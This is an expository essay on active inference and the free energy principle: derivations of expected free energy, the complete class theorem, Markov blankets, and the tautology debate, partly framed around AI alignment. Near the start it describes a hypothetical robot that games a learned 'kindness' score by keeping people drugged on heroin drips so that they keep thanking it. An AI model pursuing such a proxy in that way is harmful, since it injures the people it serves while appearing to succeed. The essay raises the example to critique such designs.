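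To make the kind drives more concrete, Byrnes imagines people rating frames from the robot's camera on five questions, such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy and whether anyone is praising the robot. Engineers train a neural network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, freeze it and add it to the intrinsic cost. The robot could get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin drips, as long as they kept thanking it. The individual scores measure the wrong things, so choosing better weights or writing the scores as factors of a prior wouldn't fix this.

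Byrnes adds that a machine with both selfish and kind drives would feel "torn", and that nobody has a strong reason to expect the kind drives to outweigh the selfish ones. Leventov (2023), in *H-JEPA Might Be Technically Alignable in a Modified Form*, replies that this ambivalence could be useful. (H-JEPA is LeCun's architecture.) He points out that people are torn in the same way, and that a totally obedient robot would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

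He proposes an "Altruism Controller" that would track how much each kind of drive usually contributes to the machine's plans in a given context. For example, saving power might normally dominate plans for small movements, while people's happiness might dominate plans for a whole day. If selfish drives contributed more than usual to a plan, the controller would make the machine reconsider at a higher level or reconfigure its planner.

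A controller of this kind needs a separate score for each set of drives. Suppose one plan gets 3 nats of preference from kind drives and 1 from selfish ones, and another gets 1 from kind drives and 3 from selfish ones. Leventov's controller might flag the more selfish plan, but an agent with only the merged prior scores both at 4 nats.

Leventov also suggests giving the critic components that check whether plans conform to ethics, epistemology, game theory and other disciplines. Byrnes replies that he doesn't have even a vague idea what code to write for this, and that he still wouldn't if only one person's opinion of those disciplines mattered.

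In a longer follow-up, Leventov dropped the separate costs. He now called the controller's numerical comparison unprincipled and proposed training the planner on plans from a language model that revises its work with the help of textbooks on ethics, rationality and science. One of his reasons was that a sum of costs can never favour self-sacrifice if the agent's death has infinite cost. A product of priors has the same problem, since a single factor of zero makes the whole product zero.

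### Goals that bargain

Ngo objects more broadly that active inference does not account for strategic interaction between goals inside one agent. Economists can describe expected utility maximisers that bargain or play games with each other. In active inference, as he understands it, separate agents can interact strategically, but everything within an agent cooperates. He thinks this misses something important, because the biggest obstacle to achieving a goal is often another of the same agent's goals.

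He defines a subagent as a cluster of roughly consistent beliefs and goals. When such clusters disagree, the usual method is to average them, weighted by precision. Suppose one subagent wants the room at 18°C and another wants it at 22°C, with equal precision. The average is 20°C, so each has a reason to exaggerate. If the second claims to want 26°C, the average rises to its preferred 22°C. The first can bring it back to 20°C by claiming to want 14°C.

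This objection about exaggeration applies only when an agent's goals belong to parts that can learn and act strategically. Factors in a preference prior and hard-wired cost terms can't misrepresent their targets. Ngo believes that human minds do have such strategic parts, since any goal that can learn from experience will develop ways to avoid or win conflicts.

His proposed remedy, which he calls coalitional agency, uses a different mechanism for each task:

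- **Beliefs:** subagents trade in a prediction market, so those that forecast well gain influence.
- **Actions:** subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the resulting reward, so those that overstate a plan's value lose by it.
- **Values:** subagents vote, and each one's favourite option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

The voting rule fits active inference well. It produces a probability distribution over outcomes, and Ngo suggests scoring plans by how far their results diverge from it. This divergence is the risk term of EFE, with a mixture of the subagents' favourite outcomes as the preference prior. But the vote gives subagents a reason to make deals. Two subagents that want different outcomes may both switch their votes to a compromise, which changes the mixture. Standard active inference takes the prior as given, so it doesn't explain how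 such a deal comes about.

Ngo conjectures that expected utility maximisers who bargained over how to make joint decisions would often arrive at a system like this one. He calls the work vague and tentative and has no proof. He says he is confused about how EFE minimisation works, and only suspects that it gives subagents a reason to exaggerate.

Jan Kulveit similarly describes the human mind as a collection of interacting predictors whose goals can conflict. In his interview with Filan, he says that game theory describes relations between agents at the same level well, but that no comparable theory covers the relation between an agent and the smaller agents that make it up. If he is right about minds, a single preference prior fitted to someone's choices would capture how their inner conflicts usually turn out but not the competing goals, so it could mispredict what the person would do if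 one of those goals became stronger.

Work on nested agents offers a partial reply. The biologist Michael Levin and the physicist Chris Fields treat cells, organs and whole organisms as agents at different scales, each with its own goals. They also allow for competition within an agent. Recording information takes energy, so an organism can't attend to everything at once, and different ways of encoding its surroundings compete for limited capacity. This competition doesn't involve offers or threats, though. Leventov, who draws on their work, accepts that game theory may predict an agent better than active inference does when the larger system around it works like a game.

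A 2024 model by Jaime Ruiz-Serra and colleagues combines active inference with game theory. Two or three agents play repeated games, and each agent has its own preferences and explicit beliefs about the others' internal states. The agents can plan strategically, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that the group as a whole doesn't necessarily minimise expected free energy. Active inference can therefore model competing goals if each goal belongs to an agent with its own prior. The larger agent they form need not then behave as if it had a single preference prior.

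## The arguments that every agent is an active inference agent

Reinforcement learners, controllers and robots with several goals each required a separate reduction to active inference, and each reduction required a suitable preference prior. Some advocates argue more generally that a suitable prior exists for any agent. Their main arguments start from the determinism of classical mechanics, a theorem in statistics, and the boundary between a system and its surroundings.

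### The precise-agent argument

Da Costa and colleagues derive expected free energy (EFE) from three assumptions:

1. The agent and its environment evolve together as a random process with three parts: the environment's path s, the agent's observations o and its actions a.
2. The agent is "precise", meaning that a detailed enough description of the environment's path determines everything the agent observes and does.
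3. The possible paths are countable, so each can have a probability of its own.

They expect a limiting argument could remove the assumption of countable paths. They defend precision by noting that classical mechanics governs people, while random fluctuations still matter for small particles.

They then interpret two distributions. P(s,o|a), the distribution over paths given a course of action, represents the agent's predictions. P(s,o), the distribution over paths when nobody has specified the action, represents its preferences. (These probabilities also depend on the past, which the notation here omits.) They conclude that

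−log P(a) = G(a)

so the courses of action with the lowest EFE are the ones the agent is most likely to take.

The proof is short. Since s determines a, every path of the environment belongs to exactly one course of action. For a path s that belongs to a, P(s) = P(a) P(s|a), and so P(s|a)/P(s) = 1/P(a). This ratio is the same for every path that belongs to a, so the average of its logarithm is

D[P(s|a)‖P(s)] = −log P(a)

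The left side is the risk. The path also determines the observations, so the ambiguity is zero and G equals the risk.

Suppose an agent at a fork goes left 90% of the time, and the weather is equally likely to be sunny or rainy whichever way it goes. "Left in the sun" and "left in the rain" each have probability 0.45 overall and 0.5 given that the agent goes left. The risk of going left is therefore log(0.5/0.45) = 0.105 nats, and the risk of going right is log(0.5/0.05) = 2.303 nats. These numbers equal −log 0.9 and −log 0.1, and they would be the same whatever the weather and whether the left path led to food or to a cliff.

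The theorem is correct, and Da Costa and colleagues accurately describe its result as behavioural equivalence. But someone must already know how a reinforcement learner behaves to write down the preferences that make it equivalent to an active inference agent.

### Preferences inferred from behaviour

The preferences in this argument are an average of the predictions, weighted by how often the agent takes each action:

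P(s) = Σ P(a) P(s|a)

Suppose a novice at darts hits the wall with seven throws in ten and the board with the other three. P(s) then gives the wall a probability of 0.7, so hitting the wall has an EFE of 0.36 nats and hitting the board has an EFE of 1.20 nats. By this measure the player prefers the wall, even though they are aiming at the board.

In simulated agents, by contrast, a designer writes the preference prior. The identity holds only if that prior equals the agent's predictions averaged over its own actions, and it usually doesn't. In the room example, the designer gave a warm room a preferred probability of 90%, but the agent chose to heat with probability 62.5%, so the room ends up warm only 75% of the time. The theorem shows that such an agent's behaviour fits some preference prior, but not necessarily the one the designer wrote.

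### Why the derivation doesn't produce curiosity

Da Costa and colleagues say their result shows that agents naturally combine exploration with exploitation. When ambiguity is zero, however, EFE has no separate term that favours clear observations. Information gain still appears when G is written in its observation form, but the preferences cancel its effect.

Suppose the left path leads to an empty room and the right path to a library, where one of 100 equally likely books lies open on a table. The agent sees where it is and, in the library, which book is open. It still goes left 90% of the time.

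| In nats | Left (empty room) | Right (library) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative expected log preference | 0.105 | 6.908 |
| Information gain | 0 | 4.605 |
| G | 0.105 | 2.303 |

The library offers 4.6 nats of information and the empty room offers none. But the agent sees each book only once in a thousand visits to the fork, so the inferred preference for seeing any one of them is very low. That adds 4.6 nats to the library's EFE, which exactly offsets the reduction from the information. An agent that avoids information therefore minimises EFE in this sense just as well as one that seeks it. Information gain can influence a simulated agent only because its designer sets the preferences independently of its behaviour.

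### Coarser and finer descriptions

People don't represent the world in enough detail to determine their actions. Da Costa and colleagues anticipate this point. They say that mental representations are usually coarser than the external states, and that their paper doesn't consider such representations. According to them, the derivation requires only that *some* sufficiently detailed description exists.

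This protects the theorem, but the identity generally fails for the coarser description that an agent would use to plan. Suppose an agent runs its heater on 80% of days. The room is warm with probability 0.9 on those days and 0.5 on the others, or 0.82 overall. If s includes only the room's temperature, the risk is 0.025 nats for heating and 0.264 for waiting. Ambiguity is the same for both, so the usual softmax gives heating a probability of 56% instead of the true 80%. If s also includes the electricity meter, which shows whether the heater ran, the risks are 0.223 and 1.609 nats, and the softmax gives exactly 80%.

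Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, derive the same identity for conservative particles, their term for systems whose own states have almost no random noise. They concede that the ambiguity term is "redundant" for describing these systems. They explain that modellers keep it in applications so that a simulated agent seeks out clear observations and so behaves like a conservative particle. This is a reason to include the term when designing an agent, but it is not a derivation of the term for agents with noisy senses.

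They also suggest that a modeller could treat sensory noise as a set of fast-changing external states. A thermometer's errors would then belong to the environment, and the environment would again determine the reading. But this also changes what counts as information. A thermometer that shows "warm" or "cold" at random normally provides no information, because its readings don't depend on the room. If its electrical noise is part of the environment, each reading provides 0.693 nats of information about that noise, and an agent that valued such information would have a reason to watch the thermometer.

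Without precision, the identity holds only if the ambiguity equals a second uncertainty, which is how surprising the action would be, on average, to someone who already knew the environment's path and the agent's observations. Precision makes both zero. Da Costa and colleagues give no reason to expect them to be equal otherwise.

### The complete class theorem

Advocates also cite the complete class theorem, a result from statistics, as evidence that any behaviour is optimal under some set of prior beliefs. Abraham Wald proved the original versions in the 1940s, and Lawrence Brown published an extension in 1981.

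The theorem concerns decision rules, which assign an action to each possible observation. Suppose an agent loses 1 if it heats a warm room and 3 if it leaves a cold room unheated, and its thermometer is right nine times in ten. Four simple rules have these expected losses:

| Rule | Expected loss if the room is warm | Expected loss if the room is cold |
|---|---|---|
| Heat after a "cold" reading | 0.1 | 0.3 |
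| Heat after a "warm" reading | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Always heat | 1 | 0 |
| Never heat | 0 | 3 |

A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Heating only after a "warm" reading is inadmissible, because heating only after a "cold" reading does better in both kinds of room. The other three rules are admissible. When there are finitely many states, the theorem guarantees that every admissible rule minimises expected loss for some prior over them.

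In the geometric proof, each rule is a point whose coordinates are its loss in a warm room and its loss in a cold room. An agent can choose between rules at random, which fills in the space between the points and produces a convex shape. Admissible rules lie on the lower left edge of that shape, where reducing one loss means increasing the other. A straight line can touch the shape at any point on this edge without cutting into it, and the slope of the line gives the prior.

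With infinitely many states, some admissible rules are optimal only in a limit. For example, estimating an unknown quantity by averaging normally distributed measurements is admissible under squared error, but no ordinary prior makes it optimal. That would require a prior spread evenly over the whole number line, and the probabilities in such a prior can't add up to one.

The theorem is weaker than advocates need. It takes the losses as given, and with these losses no prior makes it optimal to heat after a "warm" reading. An observer could reverse the losses and say that the agent wants a cold room, or make every outcome equally bad, so that any rule is optimal. Either way, the behaviour fits because the observer chose losses to fit it, and the theorem contributes nothing.

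The theorem also leads to an agent that minimises expected loss, which is the same as maximising expected utility. An active inference agent has an additional information term, so a further argument is needed to cancel that term or explain its origin. A rule can be optimal for a prior that the agent doesn't hold. For example, a thermostat's rule of heating after a "cold" reading is optimal for any prior probability of a warm room from 0.25 to 0.96, but the thermostat contains no prior.

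### Beliefs and losses can trade places

Even an observer who knew an agent's rule exactly could not work out both its beliefs and its losses. Consider two agents with the same thermometer. One thinks that a warm and a cold room are equally likely, and has the losses of 1 and 3 from before. The other thinks that the room is cold with probability 0.75, and loses 1 for either mistake. Their expected losses are:

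| | First agent: heat | First agent: don't heat | Second agent: heat | Second agent: don't heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reading | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After a "warm" reading | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After a "cold" reading | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.036 | 0.964 |

In each row, the ratio between heating and not heating is the same for both agents, so they always make the same choice. The change in probability offsets the change in loss, as in the duality that Rosas and colleagues describe. Tripling a state's probability relative to the others and dividing all its losses by three leaves every decision unchanged.

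This trade appeals to anyone who wants to express goals as beliefs, since it moves the extra loss for a cold room into the prior. But it can't remove losses altogether, because the second agent still has to count heating a warm room as a mistake. With more options, it can't even make the losses equal. Suppose a small heater has a loss of 0.4 in a warm room and 1.5 in a cold one. Dividing the cold-room losses by three gives 1 for not heating and 0.5 for the small heater, and no other divisor would make those two equal.

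The statistician Leonard Savage obtained unique probabilities from choices by assuming that a consequence has the same value in whichever state it occurs. That assumption rules out the trade, but choices alone can't show whether it is true.

A similar result holds in the decision theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1965, which assigns both a probability P and a desirability V to propositions, including propositions about the agent's own acts. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the main theorem behind it. If P and V represent an agent's preferences, so does any pair

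P′(X) = P(X) [cV(X) + d]

V′(X) = [aV(X) + b] / [cV(X) + d]

provided that ad − bc is positive, cV(X) + d is positive for every proposition X, and the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose someone thinks a room is equally likely to be warm or cold, and assigns a desirability of 1 to warm and −1 to cold. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, the probabilities change from 0.5 each to 0.75 for warm and 0.25 for cold, and the desirabilities become 0.67 and −2. Both descriptions rank a warm room above a room of unknown temperature, and that above a cold room. In the second, the person is more optimistic and minds the cold more. If desirability has no upper or lower limit, c must be zero and the probabilities are unique.

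The Jeffrey–Bolker result supports the idea that the line between belief and desire is partly conventional, but not that one can be reduced to the other. A transformation could make desirability the same for every proposition only if ad equalled bc, which the conditions exclude, so the agent always needs both a probability function and a desirability function.

The predictions and preferences of an active inference agent are just as hard to separate. The agent at the fork might be certain that left leads to food and right to nothing, and prefer food with probability 0.9. Or it might be certain that left leads to an electric shock and right to nothing, and prefer shocks with probability 0.9. In both cases, left scores 2.2 nats better and the agent goes left 90% of the time. An observer who knows what is on the left can choose between these descriptions only by assuming that the agent knows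 too.

### From Markov blankets to inference

The most ambitious argument is meant to derive inference from the physics of anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings. It depends on the idea of a Markov blanket, a set of variables whose values, once known, make two other sets of variables independent of each other. For example, the grandparents' genes don't help predict a child's genes once the parents' genes are known.

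Friston uses Markov blankets to define what counts as a thing. The variables inside a thing are its internal states, and those outside are external states. The blanket between them consists of sensory states, which internal states don't directly influence, and active states, which external states don't directly influence. In his example of a bacterium, the sensory states belong to the cell's surface and the active states to the protein filaments beneath it.

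Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, set out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Each variable in the system changes according to a fixed law plus random noise.
2. Internal and external states influence each other only through the blanket.
3. The system settles into a steady state, in which the probability of each configuration stays constant even though the system keeps moving.
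4. In the steady state, internal and external states are independent given the blanket.
5. On average, the internal and active states then move towards configurations that are less surprising under the steady-state distribution.
6. Each blanket state goes with an average internal state and with a probability distribution over external states. The average internal state can therefore represent that distribution, as if it were a belief about the outside.

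If every step holds, the system's internal states look as if they infer the external states, and its actions look as if they were chosen to keep it in its usual states. The steady-state distribution serves as the system's preferences.

### Objections to the steps

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found gaps between the steps of Friston's 2013 version. They showed that neither the absence of direct influence (step 2) nor statistical independence (step 4) implies the other. One of their counterexamples has one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable. The external and internal variables never influence each other directly, but they have a correlation of about 0.15 when the sensory and active variables are held fixed.

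They also found systems that meet both conditions but whose motion does not descend variational free energy for any belief encoded by the internal states alone. In other systems such a belief exists but can be arbitrarily far from the true posterior. The argument in the 2013 proof was that the belief and the posterior must be equal because the slope of the divergence between them is zero. But a slope of zero everywhere shows only that the divergence is constant, and the constant can be any size.

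Biehl and colleagues criticise the claim that agents that minimise free energy emerge from physics. They stress that their criticism does not affect models in which a designer assumes that an agent minimises free energy.

In their reply, Friston and colleagues write that some of these observations are correct but that "none confound the FEP" (the free energy principle). They say the principle was only ever meant for systems that meet both conditions, and acknowledge that early versions didn't make this explicit. They also accept that the divergence can be large, but argue that this is harmless if the divergence is constant, because it then doesn't change the direction in which free energy falls. They concede that nothing guarantees it will be constant. As an alternative, they suggest defining the encoded belief as the true posterior. This removes the divergence, but nobody can then specify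 the form of the belief.

The reply also weakens the conclusion, from the claim that self-organising systems minimise variational free energy to the claim that one can always read them as approximating approximate Bayesian inference, and only on average. Biehl and colleagues consider this a different proposal, which escapes their counterexamples but leaves it unclear why the supposed belief should be attributed to the internal states. The average internal state depends entirely on the blanket, so the blanket contains at least as much information about the outside as the belief does.

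### How many systems qualify

If the principle covers only systems that meet all the conditions, its generality depends on how common such systems are. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested this in linear systems with weak connections, which are simple enough to solve by hand.

They found that exact Markov blankets are rare, because influences that travel around the loop of perception and action create correlations across the boundary. In weakly connected systems these correlations are tiny, so approximate blankets are common. For example, if there is one variable of each kind and every connection between them has a strength of 0.1, their formula gives a correlation of about 0.005 between inside and outside when the blanket is held fixed.

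A second condition is harder to meet. The variables of a system out of equilibrium can circulate among equally probable states, like water in a stirred cup. Physicists call this solenoidal flow. The argument requires that this flow not link external states to active ones or sensory states to internal ones. Aguilera and colleagues found that in weakly connected linear systems, these links disappear, to a first approximation, only if active states have no direct effect on external ones and sensory states have none on internal ones. Halving the strength of the connections halves the error from these links but cuts the error in the blanket to a quarter. The systems that meet the condition have symmetrical influences between their parts, which is unusual for living things.

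Aguilera and colleagues also object to the step from averages to behaviour, even for systems that meet the argument's conditions. The argument describes how a system moves on average, over all the occasions on which its blanket is in a given state, but where the system goes next also depends on how it got there. In one two-variable example, the system spirals in towards its resting point, although the average flow suggests that it moves away. They compare this to evolution. A population may maximise its fitness on average, but that is a poor guide to what any one animal will do next.

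Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts the mathematics of Aguilera and colleagues but not that it is fatal to the principle. He agrees that free energy provides little information about linear systems, and says this is by design, "because linear systems are not interesting". That restriction is reasonable for a modelling tool, but it fits badly with a claim about every system, for which linear systems are the simplest test. Aguilera and colleagues expect stronger and nonlinear connections to make the problem worse, although they leave this to future work.

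Other defenders argue that Markov blankets are more common than critics think. Vicente Raja and colleagues argued that the free energy principle can't describe some interesting systems because those systems have no blankets. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) accepts the inference but rejects the premise, citing work in which the probability of finding a blanket approaches one as systems gain more variables. That work uses "soft blankets", which let some influence through. A soft blanket makes the inside and outside nearly independent, but the argument also needs a reason to think that small leaks cause only small errors in its later steps.

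### Whose boundary is it?

Jelle Bruineberg and three colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2021. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, from "Friston blankets". A Pearl blanket is a set of variables in a statistical model that is enough to predict another variable. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary through which a system perceives and acts. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the mathematics establishes only Pearl blankets, and that treating them as Friston blankets requires further philosophical assumptions.

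In a family tree, the parents' genes statistically separate the child's from the grandparents', but this does not imply that the child perceives its grandparents through its parents. The Markov blanket also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Biology already gives someone studying a cell's boundary reasons to look at the membrane.

Moving boundaries are another difficulty. A flame has no fixed set of molecules, and an organism constantly exchanges matter with its surroundings. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes many of the criticisms to an earlier focus on "static" blankets, and proposes blankets that can change over time. This deals with flames and organisms. But critics had also complained that many systems appear to have several blankets at once, and letting the boundary move gives a modeller even more ways to draw it.

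### Blankets over whole histories

The most thorough response to these criticisms replaces states with paths, the histories of the variables over a period of time. Da Costa writes in his thesis that a blanket over paths has turned out to be the proper way to define a thing's boundary.

Suppose heat passes from a street through a wall into a room. Even if you know the wall's present temperature, the room can provide further information about the street, because it may still hold heat from an hour ago that the wall no longer shows. But if the street and the room start out independent and are subject to independent noise, the room provides no further information about the street once you know the wall's complete temperature history.

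Friston and colleagues show that the absence of direct influence does produce a Markov blanket over paths. This closes the gap that Biehl and colleagues found between steps 2 and 4. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) emphasises that it also removes the need for a steady state. Some researchers hope to recover the older version, about states, as well. According to the "sparse coupling conjecture", a blanket over paths implies a blanket over states in systems with enough variables and strong enough nonlinearity. Da Costa reports only partial demonstrations of this conjecture.

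In the path version of the argument, the system performs inference by definition. Each history of the blanket has a most likely internal history and a probability distribution over external histories. If no two blanket histories share the same most likely internal history, that internal history identifies the distribution. Friston and colleagues then define the belief it encodes as this distribution, so the belief's divergence from the true posterior is zero and free energy equals surprise.

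The condition can fail in simple devices. Suppose a thermostat's internal switch is on whenever its sensor reads below 19 degrees. The switch stays on throughout an hour at 15 degrees or an hour at 16, so it can't encode the different beliefs about the room that those readings call for. Friston and colleagues defend the condition for nonlinear systems by noting that many mathematical mappings between sets of paths satisfy it. This shows that the condition can be met, but not that a given organism meets it, since the organism may discard most of what its senses detect.

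They also say that, because the blanket hides a system's internal states, an observer can conclude only that these states *look as if* they infer the outside. An observer can't conclude even that about systems without active states. To account for planning, they use "strange particles", whose active states affect their internal states only through the senses. Such a system looks as if it infers its own actions along with the rest of the world. The claim about "every agent" is therefore a claim about every system with the right pattern of influences.

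The step from variational to expected free energy (EFE) relies on letting the noise on the system's own states shrink to zero. The system's sensory history then determines its actions, and the probability of an action determines its EFE exactly, as in the precise-agent argument. The preferences are again the distribution of what the system senses, averaged over its own actions. A Markov blanket may separate the dart player from the room, but a player who usually hits the wall still counts as preferring to hit it.

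## Whether a framework that fits every agent explains anything

An observer who assigns preferences to an agent after watching it act can always find some that fit. If a dart player hits the wall, for example, the observer can say that the player preferred to hit the wall. Critics conclude that such a fit is not evidence for active inference.

Suppose an agent either turns on its heater or doesn't on each of ten days, which gives 1,024 possible records. A simple rule, that the agent heats whenever the room is below 19 degrees, might be right about each day with probability 0.95, so it assigns a probability of 0.60 to the record it predicts. A framework that accommodates all 1,024 records equally well assigns each one a probability of about 0.001. If the predicted record occurs, it favours the rule by about 600 to 1. Active inference applies the same standard to an agent's own models by measuring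 surprise, which for this record is 0.5 nats under the rule and 6.9 under the framework.

Researchers narrow the framework when they choose a generative model, an approximation and a way for neurons to carry it out. But *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) points out that these choices vary between applications, which makes it hard to tell what the principle predicts and what it rules out. According to *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), the main criticism of the framework is still its generality.

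### Useful and useless tautologies

Supporters concede part of the criticism. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls the principle "(almost) tautological" and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which contains no instructions for throwing a ball but can be used to simulate the ball's path.

*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) rejects this comparison because least action in physics includes the empirical claim that real objects move as its mathematics describes, which could have been false. The paper considers Noether's theorem a closer match. That theorem links each continuous symmetry in the laws of physics to a conserved quantity. For instance, if the laws are the same in every direction, angular momentum is conserved. The theorem only connects two kinds of mathematical object, much as the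 free energy principle connects a system's motion to the minimisation of variational free energy.

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes agrees that the free energy principle and Noether's theorem are both tautologies, but thinks only the theorem is useful. A physicist could prove that a molecule drifting through empty space keeps its angular momentum without citing the theorem, but would have to repeat most of its proof. Byrnes compares the free energy principle to mathematical trivia, which is true but not useful, because he has never seen a claim about the brain's algorithms that was easier to explain with the principle than without it. He accepts that the cortex predicts its inputs and learns from its errors, but that idea is older than the principle, and it has content because it could be false.

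He suggests testing any claim that the principle implies some behaviour by looking for a simple system that maintains itself without behaving that way. The agent that avoids the library at the fork is a similar counterexample to the claim that minimising expected free energy (EFE) always makes an agent curious.

Noether's theorem also lets physicists make predictions, because they can check for a symmetry without measuring the conserved quantity. But if a preference prior is just a summary of what an agent does, it cannot be checked independently of that behaviour, and the derivation only recovers the behaviour used to set the prior.

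### The thermostat quiz

Byrnes also thinks that active inference makes simple systems harder to understand. He asks what a thermostat and heater will do in four cases:

1. The thermostat's spring is a bit sticky.
2. The heater needs a signal from both of two thermostats.
3. A signal from either thermostat is enough.
4. The heater can turn on only once an hour.

People who think of the device as a feedback controller can answer easily. Byrnes bets that people who think of it as "predicting" a constant temperature would struggle, and that even researchers who have worked out the active inference equations for such devices would use ordinary control theory to answer.

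Suppose the two thermostats are in the same room, one set to 19 degrees and the other to 21. The heater stops at 19 if it needs both signals to run, and at 21 if either is enough. Treating the settings as equally precise predictions and combining them in the usual way gives 20, which is wrong in both cases. A correct active inference model has to include the wiring, but a modeller who has worked out what the wiring does already knows when the heater will stop.

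Byrnes objects to the word "prediction" here too. Unlike a thermostat, a weather-forecasting computer produces a signal now that is meant to match a different signal later. Using one word for both hides the cortex's ability to build a model and consult it when planning. In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Leventov complains that Byrnes never defines explicit and implicit prediction, but the description of the weather computer is a workable definition of the explicit kind.

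A single equation can also cover two mechanisms without distinguishing them. Byrnes argues that perception and action need different learning algorithms, because only perception gets an error signal that shows the right answer. If so, a neuroscientist needs to know which circuit learns from which signal, and can't work that out from the claim that perception and action both reduce free energy.

Leventov replies with the example of a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Someone who studied the two networks only separately would miss how each trains the other. He wants researchers to study perception and action both separately and together. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that free energy is the best description of the combined system.

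### Agents of unknown design

Control theory does well in the quiz partly because engineers designed the thermostat. Leventov argues that it gives a very incomplete picture of systems that are grown or trained, such as brains and neural networks. He adds that nobody knows whether the first artificial general intelligence will be a reinforcement learner, a transformer, a machine of LeCun's type or a swarm, or how its design will change afterwards. People who want to make it safe need a vocabulary for goals and beliefs that applies to all of these. Besides active inference, he had heard of only two physics-based candidates for such a vocabulary.

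A shared vocabulary can be useful even if it predicts nothing by itself. For example, it would let researchers notice that a problem with one agent's preferences also affects an agent of another design. But researchers who know only that an unfamiliar machine has a preference prior still don't know which outcomes the prior favours. That is what they most need to know, and they would have to learn it from the machine's behaviour or internals.

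Byrnes and Leventov also disagree about a lizard that moves to warm places when cold and cool places when hot. Byrnes supposes that its brain runs a reinforcement learning algorithm and sees no benefit in saying that the lizard predicts a constant body temperature. Leventov answers that scientists should find out which algorithm better predicts the lizard's behavior. That is good advice for a real lizard, but Byrnes's example already assumes the algorithm. Leventov also prefers active inference because it is more general and includes reinforcement learning as a limiting case. But the critics object to this generality, and researchers have also derived active inference from reinforcement learning.

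Leventov himself doubts that active inference follows from the free energy principle. The newer form of the principle concerns a system's beliefs about what is happening outside it over the same period. A planning agent also needs beliefs about the future that work as goals, and he finds the usual step from the first kind of belief to the second unconvincing. He would rather treat active inference as a separate theory inspired by the principle. This makes it easier to defend against the charge of tautology, because a theory with its own assumptions can be wrong.

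### Maps, territories and evolution

Critics also accuse advocates of confusing the map with the territory, that is, mistaking a feature of a description for a feature of the thing described. For example, the lines of equal pressure on a weather map are not physical lines in the air. Likewise, modeling a cell as performing inference doesn't show that the cell infers anything.

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston answer this in *On the map-territory fallacy fallacy* (2022). They say that systems that look *as if* they infer their surroundings behave like maps, so a scientist can describe them as maps without confusing the description with the system. They also repeat Ramstead's point that experiments can test only the models built with the free energy principle.

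Because the free energy principle can fit any agent, the failure of a particular model doesn't refute it, but a model's success is no evidence for it either. If a model of attention makes bad predictions, its designer can change the generative model and keep the principle. For the same reason, good predictions are evidence only for the generative model.

Other defenders treat the principle as an empirical theory and compare it to natural selection. Anyone can invent a story about how some trait increases fitness, but bad stories don't discredit natural selection, because biologists have a lot of detailed evidence for it. Similarly, priors invented after the fact needn't discredit the free energy principle, as long as researchers can also establish priors independently. For example, experiments suggest that people expect light to come from above and objects to move slowly. A modeller can use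 those expectations to explain an illusion that played no part in establishing them.

The comparison with natural selection answers the charge in principle, but the free energy principle has far less evidence behind it. The same defenders suggest that experiments could refute their account, which requires signals from higher to lower levels of the brain to carry estimates of precision as well as predictions. Finding that they don't would refute a theory of the brain but not the mathematics, so those who regard the principle as pure mathematics can't count such an experiment as a test of it.

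### The same charge against expected utility

Expected utility theory faces a similar objection. If a utility function can be defined over whole histories, an observer can assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else, and any behaviour then maximises utility. The theory can rule out some behaviour when someone fixes the list of outcomes in advance.

The economist Maurice Allais showed this in 1953 with a pair of choices like these:

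| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people pick A in the first choice and B in the second. In both choices, moving from A to B replaces an 11% chance of $1 million with a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. So no utility function over amounts of money can rank A higher in one choice and B higher in the other.

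An EFE agent that has a fixed preference prior over the amounts and always takes the option with the lower score can't reproduce this pattern either. The score subtracts the entropy, or spread, of an option's predicted outcomes. This term favours B by 0.38 nats in the first choice and A by 0.02 nats in the second, which is the opposite of what people do.

Both theories therefore make a prediction here that many people violate. A defender of either could distinguish "nothing" from "nothing after turning down a guaranteed million" and give the second outcome a very low utility or preferred probability. The theory would then fit, but only because the defender defined the outcomes after seeing what people chose.

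Active inference can have as much content as expected utility theory if it meets similar conditions. Researchers have to fix the priors before they see the behaviour they want to explain. Their model should have fewer adjustable parameters than its rivals, or predict well enough to justify having more. Its predictions should also hold when the situation changes.

### Predicting how neurons learn

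The best test of this kind used rat neurons in a dish. Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, compared the responses of such cultures with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, then predicted how the cultures would learn. They accept that the principle can arguably describe any biological data, so a description that fits is not enough to test it.

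The researchers stimulated each culture through 32 electrodes, using two hidden signals that switched on and off at random. Half the electrodes followed the first signal 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time, and the other half did the reverse. The task resembles separating two voices at a party. Each of 100 sessions delivered the same sequence of 256 patterns, one per second. Over the sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to one signal and some to the other.

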